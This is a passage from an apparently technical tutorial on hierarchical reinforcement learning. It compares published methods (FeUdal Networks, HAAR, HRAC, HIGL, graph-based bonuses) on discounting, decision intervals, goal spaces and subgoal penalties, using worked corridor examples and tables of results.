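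*Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Tejas Kulkarni and colleagues, introduced h-DQN and tested it on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player has to fetch a key and open a door while avoiding deadly traps. The upper level chooses an object on the screen, such as a ladder or the key, as a subgoal. The lower level pursues that subgoal until it succeeds or the episode ends, and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the object and 0 otherwise. The upper level's reward is the game score collected during that time. The designers had to supply the list of objects, which is a large part of the solution in a game where the agent almost never scores by chance.

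FeUdal Networks replaced the list with directions that the agent learns for itself. In the design of Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, the upper level builds its own numerical description of the state, and a subgoal is a direction of change in that description. The lower level's subgoal reward measures how well its recent movement matches the directions it was given:

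$$r^{I}_t = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} \cos(s_t - s_{t-i},\; g_{t-i})$$

The cosine is 1 for movement in exactly the goal direction, 0 for movement at right angles to it and −1 for movement in the opposite direction. Distance doesn't affect it, so a corridor agent told to go right earns as much per step near cell 9 as near cell 4. Vezhnevets and colleagues chose directions because a lower level can shift the state in a given direction more reliably than it can reach an arbitrary point, and because the same direction can be useful in many places.

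The upper level learns from the task reward alone. The whole agent is one neural network, so the designers could have trained the upper level's output through the lower level's errors, but the subgoals would then have become internal signals with no fixed meaning. A version trained that way, without a subgoal reward, did clearly worse. On Montezuma's Revenge, the full agent solved the first room in under 200 million steps and later scored up to 2,600 points. A flat agent with memory took more than 300 million steps to reach the 400 points that the first room is worth. Two of the learned subgoals led roughly to the ladder and the key, which Kulkarni and colleagues had picked by hand as subgoals.

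### Discount by the step or by the decision

Summing the rewards over the interval does not determine how the upper level should discount. In the corridor with $\gamma = 0.99$, the +20 is worth about 17.9 at the start, as before, if the agent discounts at every primitive step. If it instead sums the rewards within each interval and discounts once per decision, the +20 arrives with the third decision and is worth $20 \times 0.99^{2} \approx 19.6$.

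An agent that discounts by the decision is more patient than one that discounts by the step. Suppose that cell 4 offered a prize of 19 that ended the episode. An agent that discounts by the step would value the prize at $19 \times 0.99^3 \approx 18.4$ and should take it rather than continue to cell 12. If the agent discounts by the decision, the prize is worth the full 19, but it should walk on. It is also indifferent to small delays within a decision, such as arriving on the twelfth step instead of the ninth, because both steps belong to the third decision.

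When decisions vary in length, the choice can reverse the preference between a fast route and a slow one. Imagine an agent that keeps each subgoal until it reaches it, as in h-DQN, and whose lower level is good at short walks but wanders for 80 steps when told to go straight to cell 12. The upper level can name cell 12 at once or go through cells 4 and 8:

| Upper level's plan | Steps taken | Value, discounted by the step | Value, discounted by the decision |
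|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 12 directly | 80 | 9.0 | 20 |
| Cells 4, 8 and 12 | 12 | 17.9 | 19.6 |

Discounting once per decision makes the slow plan look better because it needs fewer decisions. With fixed intervals, this reversal can't happen between two routes to the same single reward, and a designer can restore most of the effect of per-step discounting by setting the upper level's discount to $0.99^4 \approx 0.961$. The +20 is then worth 18.5 at the start, rather than 17.9, because the steps inside the last interval aren't discounted.

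Published methods differ on this point, often without comment. Nachum and colleagues store the plain sum of rewards over the interval as the reward of one transition, so the standard algorithm they use discounts once per upper-level decision. Manenti and Iannelli discount every primitive step, including those inside the interval. With per-step discounting, an upper level that uses the same $\gamma$ as a flat agent has the same return for any given path, so the two can be compared directly.

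Designers can also deliberately give the two levels different discounts. For Montezuma's Revenge, Vezhnevets and colleagues used 0.99 per step in the lower level and 0.999 in the upper one, so a reward 500 steps away keeps 61% of its value for the upper level and less than 1% for the lower. When they compared upper-level discounts of 0.95 and 0.99 on other Atari games, the better choice depended on the game. The higher discount did best on Ms. Pacman, Amidar and Gravitar, but on Frostbite the agent with 0.95 beat every other agent by a factor of seven.

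An Atari score doesn't shrink with time, so in such games the discount is only an aid to learning. Where delay does real harm, it is safer to penalise it in the task reward. With a penalty of 1 for each step before the last, the 80-step walk sums to −59 and the three short walks to about +9, so discounting once per decision no longer favours the slow plan.

### Share some of the task reward with the lower level

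Strict reward hiding makes the lower level pursue bad subgoals. Suppose the agent is in cell 11 and the upper level, still untrained, sets cell 8 as the subgoal. A lower level that gets 1 for reaching its subgoal and nothing else walks back three cells. If it also gets a fraction $\zeta$ of the task reward, it receives $20\zeta$ for finishing the task in cell 12. When $\zeta$ is above about 5%, it earns more in that interval by ignoring the subgoal and finishing the task.

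The same disobedience does harm when the upper level's subgoal is the better choice. If a switch in cell 8 doubled the reward in cell 12, going back would be the right decision, and a lower level that considers only the current interval would lose 20 points. The lower level may also head for cell 12 whatever subgoal it is given. All subgoals would then have the same value, and the upper level would have nothing to learn. If the target later moved to another cell, the lower level would have to unlearn the habit.

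Manenti and Iannelli tested sharing the task reward with the lower level in Minigrid, a simple grid world with rooms and walls. The agent can turn left, turn right or move forward, and it gets the task reward for entering a green tile. The upper level picks a target tile at regular intervals, and the lower level gets a reward for reaching that tile plus $\zeta$ times the task reward. Agents whose lower level received some share of the task reward learned faster than agents with $\zeta = 0$. Manenti and Iannelli also prove that their two-level Q-learning converges under certain conditions.

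Vezhnevets and colleagues had already departed from strict hiding for the same reason. Their lower level maximises

$$R_t + \alpha R^{I}_t$$

where $R_t$ is the return from the task reward and $R^I_t$ the return from the subgoal reward. A version that trained the lower level on the subgoal reward alone did better than their other reduced versions but worse than the full agent. They also varied $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. On Gravitar and Amidar, scores clearly rose with $\alpha$, while on some other games a smaller weight did better. Even at $\alpha = 1$ the lower level still received the whole task reward, so these results concern how much obedience to add to the task reward, and they don't show that a small share of task reward would be enough. *Feature Control as Intrinsic Motivation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* uses a similar mixture, in which the lower level earns a reward for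 changing a chosen feature of the environment and another from the task.

These experiments measured learning speed or score on one task at a time, which should most favour sharing the task reward with the lower level. The main argument for hiding that reward is that the lower level can then be reused on new tasks. When Manenti and Iannelli moved the green tile to another room, an agent trained on the old target needed about 6,800 episodes to learn the new one, compared with 8,600 for an agent that started from scratch. The trained agent's lower level had learned from the subgoal reward alone, and its behaviour stayed fixed while the upper level explored. They did not repeat the test with a lower level that had received a share of the task reward, so it remains unclear how much sharing would reduce this advantage.

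A designer who has recordings of competent behaviour may not need a lower-level reward. In *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026) trained a lower level to imitate recorded agents, then trained only the upper level on the task reward. Their agent had to decide, for example, which fruit to collect alongside a partner who might want a different one. Every agent reaches a given fruit in the same way, but the right choice of fruit depends on what both agents want. The method earned more reward than three alternatives in two grid-world tasks.

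### Pay the lower level for improving the upper level's prospects

Sharing the task reward would not by itself correct the choice of door in the two-door room, because the lower level already received the penalty for each step. Its return would also have to include the steps after the door. Alternatively, the upper level's value estimates could be used for the rest of the trip.

This is the idea of HAAR, a method by Li, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Advantage-Based Auxiliary Rewards*. The upper level chooses one of several skills and runs it for $k$ steps, and its own reward is the summed task reward. The lower level's reward at each of those steps is

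$$r^{\text{low}} = \frac{1}{k}\left[\,R^{\text{up}}_t + \gamma_h V_h(s_{t+k}) - V_h(s_t)\,\right]$$

where $V_h(s)$ is the upper level's estimate of the return from state $s$. The term in brackets estimates the *advantage*, which is how much better the interval went than the upper level expected. The method divides it equally among the steps.

In the two-door room with $k = 5$ and no discounting, $V_h$ at the start is −13 for an agent that currently uses the near door. If the agent uses the near door again, it is 8 steps from the target after five steps, and the advantage is $-5 - 8 + 13 = 0$. If it tries the far door, it is 4 steps from the target after five steps, and the advantage is $-5 - 4 + 13 = 4$. The lower level gets 0 per step for the near door and 0.8 for the far one, so its reward favours the shorter trip. Unlike in MAXQ, no programmer has to work out the value of each door, but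 the upper level must already have a good estimate for the far door.

Li and colleagues prove that improving the lower level on this reward also improves the whole agent's task return. This follows because the lower level's objective is approximately a constant times the total advantage collected under the new policy, and that total equals the new policy's gain in return over the old one. The proof requires that one level stays fixed while the other improves, that each update is an improvement, and that both discount factors are close to 1.

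The approximation was loose in their experiments. Both discounts were 0.99, but the upper level's was applied per decision and the lower level's per step. With $k = 10$, an advantage 100 steps ahead keeps 90% of its weight in the agent's overall objective and 37% in the lower level's. They also updated both levels at once, which the proof doesn't cover. In the ant maze, this took about half as much experience as alternating between levels and reached the same final success rate.

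HAAR was tested on a simulated ant and a simulated swimmer in mazes, and on an ant that collects food and avoids bombs. The agents started with pre-trained skills. HAAR learned faster and performed better in the end than a method that kept the same skills frozen, and it solved the swimmer maze almost every time after fewer than 200 rounds of training. HIRO and another subgoal method made no more progress than a flat agent in the ant maze, but the agents in this test had no access to their coordinates, so the subgoal methods could not measure distances properly. The result favours HAAR where a designer has no good measure of distance, but is little evidence about tasks where one exists.

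HAAR also complicates the argument for hiding the task reward from the lower level. Its lower level learns from a reward derived from the task, but it observes only the robot's joints and never the maze. In a mirrored maze and a spiral one, agents that kept only the trained lower level learned significantly faster than agents that kept neither trained policy. Restricting what the lower level observes may therefore keep some skills reusable even when its reward comes from the task. However, the new mazes resembled the old one, and the method depends heavily on the skills it starts with. The lower level's reward also depends on value estimates that may be wrong early in training, whereas a reward based on distance to a subgoal is correct from the first step.

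### Choose the decision interval

The decision interval determines how much of the problem each level has to solve. With $c = 1$ in the corridor, the upper level picks every next cell and has as many decisions to learn as a flat agent. With $c = 12$, it only needs to pick cell 12, and the lower level has to learn the whole walk. A longer interval leaves the upper level with fewer decisions to get right, but it also gets only one sample for every $c$ the lower level collects, and the outcome of each decision is available only after $c$ steps.

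Srivastava and Jerath (2026), in *S3*, compared five intervals on Ant Maze, in which a simulated ant walks through a U-shaped corridor to a distant goal. They kept all other settings the same and measured how many steps the ant took to finish:

| Interval $c$ | Upper-level samples per million steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200,000 | Slower to finish than with 10 |
| 10 | 100,000 | Fewest steps to finish |
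| 20 | 50,000 | Learning comparable to 10 |
| 50 | 20,000 | Unstable learning |
| 100 | 10,000 | Unstable learning |

Their explanation is that five steps are too few to use what the lower level can do, while over 50 steps its errors accumulate. The test covers one task and one method. That method gives the upper level an added reward for predictable subgoals, and this reward depends on a model of where the ant will be after $c$ steps. Such predictions become harder over long intervals, so a method without the added reward might tolerate a longer interval.

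Two methods soften the trade-off. The upper level in FeUdal Networks sets a new direction at every step for the next ten steps, so it can look ahead without giving up samples. When Vezhnevets and colleagues cut that horizon to one step, performance fell, though less than with most of the other changes they tried. Li and colleagues began with long intervals, which help the agent explore, and shortened them during training, from 100 steps to 10 for the ant. Their agents generally learned faster than agents trained with short intervals throughout, and performed about equally well by the end.

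If the upper level discounts rewards per decision, changing the interval also changes how much it values distant rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 per decision, a reward 1,000 steps away keeps 90% of its value when $c = 100$ and 37% when $c = 10$. A designer who compares intervals should therefore discount per step, or adjust the per-decision discount for each interval, so that every agent is trained to maximise the same objective.

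## Choose which subgoals may be set and charge for unreachable ones

A goal-conditioned upper level can set subgoals that the lower level cannot reach in one decision interval, such as cell 12 when the lower level starts at cell 0 and has four steps. A designer can exclude such subgoals from the goal space, discourage them during training, or accept them because they still point the lower level in the right direction.

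### What a subgoal describes

The most general goal space is the state space itself. Levy and colleagues let the upper level choose any state as a subgoal, including a robot's joint positions and velocities. This space includes every possible target, but it is large. If the agent observes through a camera, the upper level has to produce a complete target image.

Designers therefore often pick a few coordinates by hand, which requires knowing which ones matter. For a simulated ant in a maze, the usual choice is its horizontal position, two of about thirty numbers in the state. *Generating Adjacency-Constrained Subgoals in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) uses positions as subgoals in a grid world where the agent must fetch a key and then open a chest. The state also records whether the agent has the key, but the subgoal doesn't need to include this, because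 the agent picks up the key by walking onto its cell. If picking up the key took a separate action, the upper level could not set that as a subgoal.

The agent can also learn its goal space. FeUdal Networks learn the goal space and both policies together from the task reward. *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Gu and colleagues, 2018) argues that this often works badly because nothing makes the learned space cover every useful subtask. The paper proposes training the goal space on a separate objective, derived from a bound on how much reward the agent can lose by using a given goal space.

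### A bound on the lost value

Let $f$ be the function that turns a state into a point in the goal space. Let $\Psi(s,g)$ be what a fully trained lower level does over the next $c$ steps when it starts in state $s$ with subgoal $g$. The lost value is

$$\text{SubOpt}(\Psi) = \sup_{s}\,\left[V^{\pi^*}(s) - V^{\pi^*_{\text{hier}}}(s)\right]$$

Here $V$ is the expected return from a state. The policy $\pi^*$ is the best one whose upper level can choose any $c$-step behaviour directly, and $\pi^*_{\text{hier}}$ is the best one whose upper level can choose behaviour only by setting a subgoal. The supremum is the largest difference over all states.

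Suppose the corridor's upper level can set only three blocks as subgoals: cells 0 to 3, 4 to 7 and 8 to 12. An agent in cell 11 with the last block as its subgoal has already reached it, so its lower level has no incentive to take the final step. It might move between cells 10 and 11 until the episode ends. Moving back and forth earns nothing, while the best policy earns 20 from cell 11, so the lost value is 20.

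Computing the lost value exactly would require solving the task. The bound instead asks how well subgoals can reproduce behaviour. For each state $s$ and each $c$-step behaviour $\pi$, let $\varphi(s,\pi)$ be a subgoal chosen to imitate that behaviour. If

$$\frac{1}{\bar w}\sum_{k=1}^{c}\gamma^{k-1}w_k\, D_{\text{TV}}\!\left(P_{\pi}(s_{t+k}\mid s_t)\,\|\,P_{\Psi(s_t,\varphi(s_t,\pi))}(s_{t+k}\mid s_t)\right) \le \epsilon$$

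holds for every state and every behaviour, then

$$\text{SubOpt}(\Psi) \le C\epsilon, \qquad C = \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma^{c}}\,R_{\max}\,\bar w$$

The first formula compares where the agent would be after $k$ steps under the original behaviour and under its imitation. $D_{\text{TV}}$, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two give every state the same probability and 1 if they never lead to the same state. The weight $w_k$ is 1 for each step before the last and $1/(1-\gamma)$ for the last. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $c = 4$, the last step carries 97% of the total weight, because the state in which an interval ends affects everything afterwards. The discounted weights sum to $\bar w = 1/(1-\gamma) = 100$.

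In the constant $C$, $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward that any state can give, and the 2 covers the gap between the best and worst possible rewards. The factor $1/(1-\gamma^c)$, about 25 here, is the discounted number of remaining decisions, each of which can repeat the error. This gives $C \approx 5{,}000\,R_{\max}$. Two policies can differ in value by at most $200\,R_{\max}$ at this discount, so the bound is informative only if $\epsilon$ is below about 4%. With $c = 50$ the constant is ten times smaller, but the subgoals then have to reproduce every 50-step behaviour.

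The condition applies even to useless behaviours. In the corridor, the upper level loses nothing by having no subgoal for "two steps right, then two steps left", but leaving that subgoal out raises $\epsilon$. The bound also assumes a fully trained lower level, so it measures only the goal space and doesn't show how the hierarchy performs during training.

Its main use is to guide the training of $f$. A network takes a state from memory and the $c$ actions that followed it, and predicts a point in the goal space. Training moves the states that followed closer to that point and moves randomly drawn states further from it. As a result, the agent's actions largely determine its position in the goal space, and details of a camera image that it can't influence have little effect. A method trained to reconstruct the image would have to keep those details.

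The guarantee doesn't fully apply to this procedure, because training averages over stored experience and the bound requires the worst case. The version of the bound that leads to this procedure also requires adding two terms to the lower level's reward, and the method can only estimate them.

In the experiments, an ant had to walk through a U-shaped corridor, push blocks aside or push a block into a chasm so that it could cross. Except on simple tasks with a moving point, only the new method performed nearly as well as an agent whose designers had chosen the ant's position as the goal space. Agents that used the whole observation as the goal space, compressed it with an autoencoder or learned the space from the task reward mostly made no progress. In a task that involved moving a small block, the learned space responded more strongly to the block's position than to the ant's, although no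 one had specified that the block mattered.

### Learned spaces compared with coordinates

A learned goal space can be unreliable in places the agent has hardly visited. *Probabilistic Subgoal Representations for Hierarchical Reinforcement learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a Gaussian process, which gives a distribution over possible functions instead of a single one. The method, HLPS, assumes that similar states should have similar representations, and learns from data how far that similarity extends. A separate training objective pulls the representations of consecutive states together and pushes apart those of states separated by one decision interval.

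They compared it with LESSON, which learns a single fixed mapping, and with several methods that use hand-picked coordinates. The table gives success rates after five million steps in mazes without random disturbances:

| Method | Goal space | Ant Maze | Ant Push | Ant Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLPS | Learned, probabilistic | 96% | 90% | 74% |
| LESSON | Learned, single mapping | 89% | 74% | 54% |
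| HRAC | Hand-picked, nearby subgoals only | 90% | 1% | 45% |
| HIRO | Hand-picked | 71% | 0% | 13% |
| Position baseline | Ant's x and y | 64% | 70% | 28% |

The learned spaces did best overall, but the table doesn't isolate the effect of the goal space because the training algorithms also differed. On Ant Push, the position baseline succeeded 70% of the time and HRAC 1%, although HRAC's designers also used the ant's position in their own experiments. Wang and colleagues provided better evidence by adding the probabilistic representation to a reduced version of their own method, whose final performance then rose considerably.

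The advantage of learning the subgoal space is clearest when nobody can supply coordinates. When a small overhead image replaced the ant's position in a noisy maze with sparse reward, HLPS succeeded 79% of the time and HRAC never did. A learned space can also be reused in another task. An agent that started Ant Push with the representation and lower level from Ant Fall learned faster and ended with a higher success rate than one that started from scratch.

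### What the upper level learns from a miss

None of these spaces prevents the upper level from setting a subgoal too far away. Suppose the agent is in cell 0, the upper level sets cell 12 as the subgoal, and the lower level moves straight towards it. After four steps the agent is in cell 4, the task reward is 0, and the upper level stores the transition (cell 0, subgoal 12, reward 0, cell 4). If it had set cell 4 as the subgoal, only the subgoal in the stored transition would be different. Q-learning therefore gives both subgoals the same value, and the upper level learns nothing from the agent's failure to reach cell 12.

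In this case it doesn't need to, because the distant subgoal is in the right direction. The agent will be in cell 8 after the next decision whether the upper level sets cell 12 again or sets cell 8. This is also why FeUdal Networks can use directions with no end point.

Nearby subgoals still have advantages. If distant ones are allowed, the upper level has to compare 13 subgoals from cell 0 instead of the five within four steps, and the difference is far larger in a two-dimensional maze. A lower level that is rewarded only on arrival also earns nothing during the four-step interval when its subgoal is cell 12. Distance-based rewards avoid that problem but can lead the lower level in the wrong direction. In a U-shaped maze, the end is close to the start in a straight line, so a lower level that minimises that distance will push against the wall between them. A subgoal at the bend, which is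 fewer steps away, would lead it around the wall.

The argument for distant subgoals also fails if the lower level has practised only short walks and so wanders when the subgoal is 12 cells away.

### Test some subgoals and charge for misses

The method of Levy and colleagues stores the state reached in place of a missed subgoal, so the walk above leaves the upper level with a record of choosing cell 4 and none of choosing cell 12. Its network's estimate of the value of choosing cell 12 is then arbitrary, and if it is too high, the upper level keeps choosing that cell.

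Their remedy is called subgoal testing. The upper level proposes a subgoal, and on 30% of decisions the method selects it for a test. During a test the lower level follows its current policy exactly, without the random variation that it otherwise adds to explore. It has $H$ actions to reach the subgoal. If it misses, the upper level stores an extra transition. With $H = 4$ and cell 12 as both the subgoal and the goal of the task, this is

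$$[\,\text{state}=0,\ \text{subgoal}=12,\ \text{reward}=-H=-4,\ \text{next state}=4,\ \text{goal}=12,\ \text{discount}=0\,]$$

The discount of 0 makes the value of this choice exactly −4, whatever happens next. With the usual discount, the value would also depend on where the lower level left the agent, which changes as the lower level learns.

A tested subgoal that the agent reaches half the time therefore costs $0.5 \times 4 = 2$ on average. If the method tests 30% of decisions, the average over all decisions that name this subgoal is 0.6. The effect on the learned value is smaller still. Suppose that the upper level names cell 4 from cell 0 a hundred times. Fifty attempts succeed, and each success has a value of −2, because the upper level's reward is −1 for every subgoal except the one that completes the task. Of the fifty misses, the method tests fifteen and stores −4 for each, while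 the other 35 leave no trace under the name of cell 4. The value settles at

$$\frac{50 \times (-2) + 15 \times (-4)}{65} \approx -2.5$$

A partly trained lower level therefore reduces the subgoal's value only slightly, and the upper level can keep setting that subgoal so the lower level gets practice. If the lower level always reaches cell 4, testing has no effect. No lower level can reach cell 12 from cell 0, so every transition stored for cell 12 carries the penalty and its value falls to −4.

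In a three-level variant without subgoal testing, the upper levels learned to set subgoals that the levels below could never reach in time, and they assigned these subgoals high values. A second three-level variant penalized every missed subgoal, including those missed while the lower levels were exploring at random. It also did much worse than the full method, probably because its subgoals were too cautious. Random errors cause more misses when subgoals are distant. If each step has a 10% chance of going the wrong way, an otherwise perfect agent that starts in the middle of the corridor and has four steps reaches a cell two steps away 96% of the time, and a cell four steps away 66% of the time.

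For small problems where values are stored in a table, Levy and colleagues use a simpler method. They start every value at or below the worst possible return, so a subgoal has a low value until the agent has reached it.

### How large the charge should be

The right charge depends on how much the alternatives cost. Suppose that the lower level always reaches a cell two steps away, reaches one four steps away 80% of the time, and never reaches cell 12 from cell 0. The method again tests 30% of decisions, and there is no discounting. The upper level can move in steps of four cells, move in steps of two, or ask for cell 12 at once. Its learned values for the three plans at cell 0 are:

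| Charge for a tested miss | Cells 4, 8, 12 | Cells 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 | Cell 12 at once | Preferred plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.0 | −5 | −1 | Cell 12 at once |
| 4 | −2.6 | −5 | −4 | Cells 4, 8, 12 |
| 20 | −5.7 | −5 | −20 | Steps of two cells |

With a penalty of 1, the upper level prefers the useless subgoal. The discount of 0 ends the calculation after the miss, so the upper level compares a single penalty of 1 with a total of 2 for a workable plan. With a penalty of 20, it chooses subgoals two cells away when subgoals four cells away would be faster. If each miss leaves the agent where it started, the four-cell subgoals take it to the end in 15 primitive steps on average. The two-cell subgoals take 22, because the agent waits out the rest of each interval. Any penalty between about 2.3 and 14 makes the upper level choose the four-cell subgoals here.

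Levy and colleagues' penalty of $-H$ is large enough because they limit each level to $H$ attempts and keep its estimated values between $-H$ and 0, so no plan can look worse than an unreachable subgoal. A designer who copies the penalty without these limits loses this protection. In a corridor that needed seven subgoals, a workable plan would incur a total penalty of 6, so a penalty of 4 for an unreachable subgoal would again make that subgoal look better.

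When the lower level is reliable, a penalty that is too high is safer than one that is too low, because subgoals it always reaches never incur the penalty. Early in training, the lower level often misses its subgoals, so a high penalty pushes the upper level to set subgoals so close that the lower level never practises anything harder.

### Limit subgoals to a neighbourhood

HRAC, the method of Zhang and colleagues, avoids waiting for misses by estimating in advance which subgoals are within reach. It uses the *shortest transition distance* $d_{\text{st}}(s,s')$, the expected number of steps that the fastest possible policy needs to get from one state to another. Unlike a straight-line distance, it accounts for walls. The upper level should choose only from the $k$-step neighbourhood

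$$\mathcal{G}_A(s,k) = \{\,g : d_{\text{st}}(s,g) \le k\,\}$$

where $k$ is the decision interval. In the corridor with $k = 4$, this leaves cells 0 to 4 when the agent is in cell 0, and cells 2 to 10 when it is in cell 6.

They prove that this restriction loses no reward if moves have predictable results, the agent can get from every state to every other, and the lower level always takes a shortest path. Under these conditions, the state $k$ steps along a shortest path to a distant subgoal can replace that subgoal. The first $k$ steps of a shortest path are themselves a shortest path, so the lower level makes the same moves for either subgoal. The proof does not cover a lower level still in training, which may not always take a shortest path.

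When transitions are random, some loss is possible. Suppose a gate has a 20% chance of opening at each step and lets the agent through at once. Getting through takes five steps on average, so the far side lies outside a four-step neighbourhood, even though the agent would get there within four steps 59% of the time. *Adjacency Constraint for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) therefore defines a wider neighbourhood that includes every subgoal the agent has any chance of reaching in $k$ steps. The paper proves that the remaining loss has a limit that depends on how random the transitions are.

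A strict limit is hard to train with, so HRAC uses a soft one. The upper level maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left[\gamma^{t} R^{\text{up}}_{kt} - \eta\,\max\!\left(\frac{d_{\text{st}}(s_{kt},g_{kt})}{k}-1,\;0\right)\right]$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the limit and $T$ is the number of decisions. From cell 0, the term after $\eta$ is 0 for cell 4, 1 for cell 8 and 2 for cell 12. It is also 0 for cells 1, 2 and 3, so it gives the upper level no reason to prefer a timid subgoal to a bold one within reach. This is also why a large $\eta$ does no harm in theory, and of the values tried, up to 20, larger ones generally gave better and more stable results.

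The method has to learn the distances from experience. It keeps a table of the states it has visited and marks two of them as neighbours if the agent has ever gone from one to the other within $k$ steps. A network learns to place neighbours close together and other pairs further apart, and the distance between a state and a subgoal in this network's output replaces $d_{\text{st}}$ in the formula. Early in training, when the lower level still takes detours, the table will miss some pairs that a better lower level could connect within $k$ steps. This makes the neighbourhood too small, so the upper level sets subgoals closer than it needs to.

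HRAC learned faster than HIRO and reached a higher final reward on four of five tasks, and did about as well on the fifth, a maze with frequent rewards. It also outperformed a version that subtracted 1 from the upper level's reward whenever the network classified a subgoal as too distant. One likely reason is that the soft limit gives the upper level a direction in which to move the subgoal, whereas a penalty only marks the chosen subgoal as bad. However, the comparison tested only one penalty size, and the best size varies with the task.

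### Point nearby subgoals in a useful direction

Within the neighbourhood, HRAC's limit treats all subgoals alike, including those that lead back to places the agent knows well. Kim, Seo and Shin (2021), in *Landmark-Guided Subgoal Generation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, add a direction. Their method, HIGL, works in four steps:

1. It selects landmarks from the states visited so far. In most tasks, it chose 20 that lie far apart and 20 that were unfamiliar to a network trained on past states.
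2. It connects the current state, the landmarks and the final goal in a graph, estimates the distances with the lower level's value function, and removes long connections, for which those estimates are unreliable.
3. It finds the shortest path to the goal and takes the first landmark on it.
4. It places a target a fixed distance from the agent in the direction of that landmark, and trains the upper level to set subgoals near this target.

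The target and the extra loss for the upper level are

$$g^{\text{target}} = g^{\text{now}} + \delta\,\frac{g^{\text{landmark}} - g^{\text{now}}}{\lVert g^{\text{landmark}} - g^{\text{now}}\rVert_2}, \qquad L = \max\left(\lVert \psi(g^{\text{target}}) - \psi(g)\rVert_2 - \varepsilon_k,\ 0\right)$$

where $\psi$ is HRAC's distance network and $\varepsilon_k$ is the distance in its output that corresponds to $k$ steps. On an ant maze with sparse reward, HIGL succeeded 65.1% of the time, compared with 17.6% for HRAC.

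The loss keeps the subgoal close to the target, but not necessarily close to the agent. If the agent is in cell 4, the landmark is cell 9 and $\delta$ is two cells, the target is cell 6. With $k = 4$, the loss is still 0 for a subgoal in cell 10, six steps from the agent. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) makes this objection and splits the loss in two. One term keeps the subgoal within reach of the current state, and the other draws it towards the landmark.

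### Reward subgoals for being well connected

More recent methods build the estimate of reachability into the upper level's reward. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Spatial Information into Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Graph Representations*, have the agent build a graph of visited states as it explores. Each time it moves between two of them, their connection becomes stronger. A network learns to predict the strength of any connection, including those to states outside the graph, and the upper level receives

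$$r_h = r_{\text{ext}} + \alpha_h\, C(s_t, g_t)$$

where $r_{\text{ext}}$ is the task reward, $C$ the predicted strength and $\alpha_h$ its weight. The lower level receives a similar bonus. Across several ant tasks and four existing methods, giving both levels a bonus worked best. The upper level's bonus alone helped more than the lower level's, especially where the task reward was sparse. The full version took about twice as long to train as the methods it extended, mostly because it compares each new state with the whole graph. Updating the graph less often saved much of that time at a small loss in success.

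This graph has no directions, so it treats falling off a ledge and climbing back up as equally easy. G2QDR, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Connectivity to Rewards*, stores the two directions separately. It can also subtract a penalty for subgoals that are easier to reach than to leave:

$$r_{hp} = -\alpha_{hp}\,\max\left(C(s_t,g_t) - C(g_t,s_t),\ 0\right)$$

They added each type of graph to four methods and trained for 20,000 episodes, with ten runs each. The success rates with HLPS were:

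| Task | HLPS alone | Undirected graph | Directed, upper-level bonus only | Directed, both bonuses | Directed, bonuses and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Maze (U-shaped) | 78% | 94% | 91% | 95% | 90% |
| Ant Push | 73% | 79% | 79% | 78% | 86% |
| Ant Fall | 71% | 64% | 77% | 77% | 79% |
| Pusher (robot arm) | 56% | 62% | 66% | 77% | 75% |

Directions helped most on Ant Fall and Pusher, where some changes are hard to undo. The penalty slightly hurt all four methods in the U-shaped maze, probably because it restricts exploration where the agent can easily turn back. On Ant Fall, it helped two methods a little and slightly hurt the other two. The agent has to push a block into a chasm in that task, so a strong penalty on irreversible subgoals would prevent it from solving the task. Some of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

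Unlike HRAC's soft limit, a connectivity bonus keeps rising as the subgoal gets closer. Suppose the corridor's graph comes from straight walks to the right and the strength of a connection is one divided by the number of steps. The strength is then 0.5 for a subgoal two cells ahead and 0.25 for one four cells ahead. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha_h = 1$, setting subgoals four cells ahead earns 17.9 from the task and 0.7 in bonuses, for a total of 18.6. Setting them two cells ahead earns 16.2 from the task, because the agent arrives later, and 2.7 in bonuses, for a total of 18.9. The bonus therefore leads the upper level to choose the closer subgoals, even though the lower level can reach both.

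Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their bonus changes which policy is best. They start without it while the graph is incomplete, increase it gradually, and reduce it to zero before training ends. On the Pusher task, applying the full bonus from the first episode slowed learning, and keeping it high in later episodes gave worse results than phasing it out.

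## Add extra reward for the upper level without changing the best policy

Designers accept bonuses that must be phased out, like that of Zhang and colleagues, because the task reward alone gives the upper level very little to learn from. An early episode in the corridor usually produces 25 upper-level transitions, all with zero reward, so the upper level cannot learn from them that the agent was closer to success in cell 8 than in cell 0. An extra reward can provide that information after a single decision. Many extra rewards change which policy is best, but one form provably does not.

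### How a bonus for reached subgoals favours waiting

Suppose the designer gives the upper level a bonus of +1 whenever the lower level reaches its subgoal. An agent that goes straight through cells 4, 8 and 12 receives 20 for the task and 3 in bonuses, a total of 23 without discounting.

But the upper level can set cell 0 as the goal while the agent is in cell 0. The lower level then pushes against the wall for four steps, ends the interval in cell 0 and earns the bonus. An agent that does this 22 times has 12 steps left, just enough to walk to cell 12, and earns 22 + 3 + 20 = 45. Even an agent that never leaves cell 0 earns 25, more than the agent that finishes the task as fast as possible.

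Discounting doesn't remove the problem. With $\gamma = 0.99$ per step and each bonus paid on the last step of its interval, going straight is worth 20.7 and waiting first is worth 23.0. A bonus below about 0.82 would make the direct route best again, but that limit depends on the length of the corridor and the size of the final reward. Without discounting, waiting is better with any positive bonus.

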